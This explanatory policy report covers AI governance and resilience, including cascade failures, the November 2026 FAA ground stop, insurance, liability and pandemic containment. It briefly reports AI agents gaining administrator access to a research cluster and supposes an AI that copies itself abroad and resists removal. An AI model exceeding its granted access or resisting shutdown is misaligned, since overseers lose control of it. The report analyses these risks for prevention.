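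Britain wants to pursue an AI charter through the G20, which includes both the US and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the plan to Parliament on 30 November, Al Bayan reports. The charter's four parts cover people's ability to intervene when a system departs from its goals, disclosure of risks and incidents, evaluation by independent experts, and support for beneficial uses. It would not halt AI development. Britain's AI Security Institute could also test models for countries that lack the expertise.

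In the White House accord, the companies agreed on steps that some of them had already taken or promised. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies examines the wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, so a company that doesn't adopt them breaks no promise. They use "will" only when they commit to meeting regularly. The accord does mention that governments might later turn its steps into law.

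The US-China channel is narrower and possibly more useful. If AI agents attacked an American power company from servers in China, officials in Washington might take it for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation, even between governments that distrust each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the channel to measures the US and the Soviet Union used to avoid accidental conflict. The channel imposes no limits on AI, and other countries have no access to it.

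Countries outside these groups are used to having little influence. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, and none was African. In the 20 jurisdictions they surveyed, only 22 per cent of provisions were in binding law. Eleven had at least one provision for every stage from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only five had more than one for each. Schwab and colleagues argue that these countries can close many gaps at home before the world agrees on which AI abilities to prohibit.

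### A dangerous ability in a model hosted abroad

Suppose security researchers in São Paulo discover that a chatbot run by an American company on US servers can guide people through an attack on hospital networks. The researchers can write to the company, but Brazil's binding rules on AI risk assessment cover only synthetic material in election campaigns and the courts' own use of AI, so they don't require the company to respond. If the company sells the model in the EU and the model has already caused serious harm, it must inform the EU's AI Office, but that duty doesn't include informing Brazil.

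The researchers can demonstrate what the public version does. They would need help from the developer, or from an institute with deeper access such as Britain's, to learn how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. When the company announces a fix, they can test whether their attack still works. This is much easier than looking for a secret training run, but they learn nothing from it about copies that the company uses internally.

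If the fix fails, Brazil can order internet providers to block the service, as its Supreme Court did with the social network X in 2024. The block would keep Brazilian hospitals from using the model to find their weaknesses, but an attacker in another country could still use it against them. Brazil could also prosecute an attacker after an attack. Prohibitions in the surveyed jurisdictions concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so they usually apply only once someone has misused it.

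Only the company or the American government could switch the model off for everyone. Neither has a duty to do so at Brazil's request, and the American government may see no reason to, so the model could keep running while Brazil is in danger. A modest agreement could help. Each country that hosts frontier developers could name an office that must answer a documented warning within 72 hours, and give reasons if it lets the model keep running. The host country would still make the decision, but the warning would be harder to ignore.

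European rules might also protect Brazil indirectly, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. Some argue that a company can give European customers fuller documentation and sell the same model elsewhere with less disclosure. Others argue that the Code of Practice mostly requires changes to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much, so customers everywhere get the safer one. For the hospital attack, Brazil would benefit if the company retrained the model to refuse, but not if it only filtered users' requests in Europe.

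If, however, the company has published the model's weights, the researchers can test the model thoroughly without asking anyone, but attackers can remove its safeguards just as easily. A corrected version does not replace the copies people already have. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and 99 per cent of them deleted it on request, 100 copies would remain, and their owners could make more. Publishing the warning could alert attackers as well as hospitals. Outside testing therefore has to happen before release.

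Openly released models also limit how long a government can keep an ability out of reach by restricting hosted models. Mint's mid-2026 commentary puts China's best models only months behind America's and notes that most are open-weight. By its estimate, restrictions on the leading American models will gain months, or a year at most. In the Brazilian case, hospitals would have that long to repair their networks before anyone could download a model able to attack them.

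## Limiting the damage when prevention fails

Most rules for developers aim to stop a dangerous model before it does harm. If nobody answered the warning from São Paulo and attackers reached Brazilian hospitals, patients' safety would depend on whether staff could disconnect the affected machines, work without them and transfer patients elsewhere. Preparing hospitals to do this also helps with software bugs and power cuts, so a government can start without knowing what will go wrong.

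If each failure causes an average of *R* more, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − *R*) failures, including the first. When *R* is 0.9, that total is 10. Preventing half of the initial failures would reduce the expected total to 5 for each initial failure that would otherwise have occurred, while lowering *R* to 0.6 would reduce it to 2.5.

Containment achieves more in tightly connected systems, so it deserves the most attention there. To have the same effect as halving the initial failures, it has to reduce *R* to 2*R* − 1, which means from 0.9 to 0.8, or from 0.6 to 0.2. If *R* is already below 0.5, halving the initial failures prevents more failures than stopping the spread entirely.

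This comparison keeps the formula's simplifications, such as equally large failures and a constant *R*, and leaves out what each measure costs. Nobody knows *R* for systems that rely on AI, so a government cannot use the formula to decide how to divide its budget.

### The American flight stoppage of November 2026

A recent failure in American aviation shows how far a local fault can spread. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct long-distance flights in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such halt since 11 September 2001. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all of them caused by the halt.

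Some people suspected AI. Three days earlier, the FAA had expanded SMART, an AI tool for managing air traffic, to the airspace of all 22 centres, and Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase had breakdowns in the same week. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that he believed the cause was "the SI", meaning superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*). He was repeating a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had already said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", and the company behind SMART also denied any link.

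Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) describes the more ordinary explanation Bedford gave Congress. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, failed to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. Signals then flooded the network over a backup copper line. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable.

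The parties still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. Cisco, which made the older routers, wrote that L3Harris had put routers with a certain broadcasting feature in the wrong parts of the network, as Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports. None of these explanations involves AI. Each party has an interest in its own version, and Duffy is also asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system. He requested an independent investigation on 2 December.

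More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all of them landed safely. Controllers still had some radar and radio, and they followed procedures that they and the pilots had trained for. Medical and police flights continued, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Nationwide FAA Ground Stop After Telecom Outage*. The halt contained the danger but disrupted traffic. In Hindustan Times' *FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says nationwide ground stop for ‘the right reasons,'* Bedford estimates that airlines operated only 8,000 of the 20,000 flights remaining that day. He expected another 4,000 to 5,000 cancellations on Saturday because crews were in the wrong places.

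The stoppage shows how badly experts can misjudge where a failure will spread, though it shows very little about AI if the official explanation holds. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy's department had expected work at such a remote site to have almost no effect on national traffic, and that L3Harris had completed 68 earlier installations without incident, a record Senator Maria Cantwell raised at the hearing. But if every installation had a 1 per cent chance of causing such a failure, there would still be about a 50 per cent chance of completing 68 in a row without one. An AI developer's long run of harmless updates is equally weak evidence that the next one is safe.

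### Keeping failures apart

Using different suppliers keeps one fault from reaching everyone, but some users have to accept a worse product. Suppose twenty hospitals share a model that fails on 1 per cent of days, and a regulator moves ten of them to a weaker model that fails independently on 2 per cent. The expected number of hospital failures rises by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 a day, but all twenty fail together on only one day in 5,000 instead of one in 100.

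Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a hospital's failure does when no neighbour can help. If ten hospitals failing together do ten times the harm of one, the move is worthwhile only if all twenty failing together do more than about 30 times the harm of one. If half of the better model's failures also affect the weaker one, that threshold rises to 40 times. Kim and colleagues' finding that different models often make the same mistakes suggests that such overlap is likely.

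Mixed equipment can also fail because its parts don't work together. L3Harris blames the flight stoppage on this kind of failure, between new Juniper routers and old Cisco ones. Duffy and Cisco reply that the two work together if properly integrated. Even if they are right, the integration takes testing that a uniform network would not need.

Operators can also limit the connections between systems. The FAA's network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The agency then switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. For AI agents, the equivalent would be passwords that each open only one system and an hourly limit on how many outside machines an agent may contact.

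Looser links slow the spread of repairs as well as faults. If a developer sends each update to a quarter of its customers per week, a fault that shows within days reaches only the first quarter. But if the update closes a security hole, the other three quarters remain exposed for the first week, and attackers can study the update to learn where the hole is. A developer therefore needs a faster procedure for urgent repairs, but a faulty repair released that way could reach every customer at once.

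Automatic halts act faster than people can. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent limit halted trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. China introduced similar halts in January 2016 but dropped them after four trading days because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, which can speed up the fall that a halt is meant to interrupt.

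An operator could likewise cut off any AI agent that exceeds its limits. The switch has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, which is hard to ensure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The operator must also be able to do without the agent, which is harder for an emergency department than for a stock exchange, because an exchange can close for 15 minutes without injuring anyone.

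### Working without the system

If a hospital's AI model stops ranking patients, nurses need to be able to rank them by hand, and nurses who rarely do this lose practice. A study published in 2025 examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that a fallback can weaken when it isn't used. Ranking patients by hand one day a month would keep nurses in practice, though decisions on that day would be slower or less accurate.

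Spare capacity determines how quickly an organisation recovers. Suppose a laboratory can process 1,000 samples a day, usually receives 950, and loses one day to an outage. It needs 19 days to clear the backlog. If it usually received 800, it would need four. But spare equipment and staff cost money every day, and a laboratory that pays for them may lose contracts to one that doesn't. Regulators may therefore have to require a minimum amount of spare capacity, as they do with bank capital.

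A backup also has to be separate from the thing it replaces. In Bedford's account, the flood of signals spread over the backup line. A hospital that keeps a second AI model in reserve gains little if both models run in the same data centre. The second model also may not have the capacity to serve thousands of hospitals switching to it at once.

### Finding the fault and paying for it

It took hours to trace the trouble to El Dorado, with help from an FAA employee, and Cisco's report says the trouble lasted longer because L3Harris was slow to detect it. When officials later questioned L3Harris and the two router makers on a conference call, the companies seemed to blame one another. Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. L3Harris replied that officials had begun reading them at its headquarters the day after the stoppage, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe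 of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

An AI model's failure in a hospital could involve at least four organisations: the hospital, its software supplier, the model's developer and the company that owns the data centre. They should agree in advance who calls whom, and which records each must hand over within hours. Even a thorough investigation does not guarantee repairs. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor also disrupted American air traffic, and the FAA found that an alarm for overloaded routers had failed. Seventeen years later, an overload on the same network was again detected late.

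Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives companies a reason to prevent failures but also a reason to hide them. Aviation deals with this conflict by separating accident investigations from lawsuits. An AI law could do the same by letting investigators use a company's report of a failure but not letting victims use it as evidence in court. Victims would then find it harder to win compensation, so the protection should not cover gross negligence.

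A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI systems. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Producers will then have to pay compensation if a defective product kills or injures someone or damages their property or data, and victims will not need to prove that the producer was careless. But the directive covers only harm to individuals, so a hospital cannot use it to recover income it loses during an outage. Liability rules also cannot make a company pay more than it owns.

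Insurance can cover ordinary losses but is poorly suited to simultaneous ones. An insurer that covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $10 million loss, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $200 million. If all the hospitals rely on one model that fails once a century, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and $10 billion in the year the model fails. Few insurers would keep $10 billion in reserve for that. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks from their cyber policies.

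American nuclear operators share this kind of risk by law. Each buys $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. AI developers could do something similar, although $16 billion is small compared with the losses a worldwide failure might cause. Insurance might be more useful for the information insurers would collect. An insurer that could lose $10 billion needs to know which model each hospital uses, and almost nobody knows this now.

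### Containing an outbreak

Diseases that spread from person to person often start with *R* above 1, so the first task is to slow them down. In the earlier example, with *R* at 2 and each round lasting five days, a single case led to about a million new cases in the twentieth round. If masks, better ventilation and isolation reduced *R* to 1.2, there would be about 38 new cases in that round. The outbreak would still be growing, but scientists would have had time to work on a vaccine.

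They would need that time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, compared with about 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccine authorised in the West. At *R* = 2, even a vaccine that met the 100-day target would arrive after the disease had spread widely, and factories would still have to make billions of doses.

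Early detection helps for the same reason. Doctors may not notice a new disease until many patients have similar symptoms. Laboratories can find it sooner if they regularly sequence all the genetic material in samples from sewage or air travellers, since this works even when they don't know what they are looking for. If they detected the disease ten days earlier, the response would begin when each round of infection produced only a quarter as many new cases. But most unfamiliar sequences are harmless, so someone has to pay experts to examine them, and governments have to be willing to act before many people are ill.

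Protective equipment works against pathogens that nobody has seen before, including any designed with AI to escape existing vaccines. Suppose respirators, which are close-fitting masks, prevent 80 per cent of the infections their wearers would otherwise catch. If 70 per cent of people wore them at all relevant times, *R* would fall from 2 to 0.88 and the outbreak would shrink. Real use would be less consistent. The equipment also has to exist before an outbreak starts. In March 2020, American officials had about 1 per cent of the respirators they thought a severe pandemic would require.

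Treatments mainly save people who are already ill, which also keeps hospitals and other services running. Companies can develop and store drugs that work against whole families of viruses, but an unfamiliar pathogen may not respond to them. Stockpiled drugs are therefore a less reliable protection than stockpiled respirators.

Most of these ideas are old but hard to put into practice. RAND and Helena held a workshop in May 2026 where experts started from measures produced at an earlier workshop in January. For each measure, they had to specify how to recognise success, what resources it needs, who must take part and what might prevent it. For a stock of respirators, this would mean deciding who pays for storage, how quickly the respirators must reach hospitals and who replaces expired ones. The proceedings contain expert judgements, so only exercises or a real outbreak would show whether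 such plans work.

### Who would carry out the work

The International Risk Governance Center, a research centre at the Swiss university EPFL, published guidelines for systemic risks in 2018. They describe seven steps, which users can repeat or reorder. The table applies these steps to hospitals' dependence on AI. The tasks and suggested bodies are illustrations and do not come from the guidelines.

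| Step | Task for hospitals that use AI | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explore the system and its boundaries | Trace which models hospitals rely on | Health authorities, with suppliers' records |
| Develop scenarios | Work through a faulty update, an attack and a sudden withdrawal | AI security institutes and hospital staff |
| Set goals and tolerable levels of risk | Decide how long emergency care may run without its software | Elected governments |
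| Develop strategies together | Choose substitutes, spare staff and limits on links | Regulators, hospitals and developers |
| Deal with obstacles and sudden shifts | Act if a supplier refuses or a new danger appears | A crisis team with temporary powers |
| Decide, test and implement | Rehearse a day without the model | Hospitals, with outside inspectors |
| Monitor, learn and adapt | Investigate failures and revise the plan | An independent investigation board |

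A national health authority could start on most of these steps without a treaty. The third is the hardest to carry out across borders. Brazil can decide how long its hospitals must be able to work without a model, but it cannot limit the risk an American developer takes with that model. No organization is responsible for the last step, because AI has no equivalent of the boards that investigate air crashes.

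The Center wrote the guidelines for organisations that want to understand their own place in a larger system. The process depends on someone being in charge, but nobody is in charge of AI's place in the world economy. The steps are sensible, but that is not evidence that they reduce disasters, and a ministry could complete all seven on paper without buying any backup systems.

### Harm that nobody can repair

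Preparing for recovery cannot replace preventing human extinction or a lasting loss of control, because resilience helps only if enough people and institutions remain to recover. If an AI system copied itself to computers in many countries and resisted every attempt to remove it, extra nurses and insurance would not restore human control. The cascade formula would also be misleading, because the system could look for links its opponents had left open, and *R* would rise as it found them.

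Some preparation, however, makes prevention easier. A government will hesitate to order a dangerous model off the market if every emergency department depends on it. The American directive that disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 did less harm than it might have because many customers could switch to an older model. If hospitals can work without AI, officials are freer to order a model switched off early, while such an order still works.

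Protection may also encourage recklessness. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks and so cancelled out the benefit. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this with American seat belt laws and found that the laws saved lives, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. But drivers risk their own lives, whereas an AI developer may suffer little when a hospital fails. Banks that expected governments to rescue them are a closer and less reassuring comparison.

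If better containment cut *R* from 0.9 to 0.6, developers would have to cause four times as many initial failures to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. If they responded by taking 20 per cent more risk of every kind, the expected number of ordinary failures would still fall by 70 per cent. But the chance of an irreversible disaster would rise by 20 per cent, because better containment would not offset the added risk. Governments that invest in resilience should therefore keep strict limits on models that might cause such a disaster. They could also charge developers part of the cost of the backups that their products make necessary.
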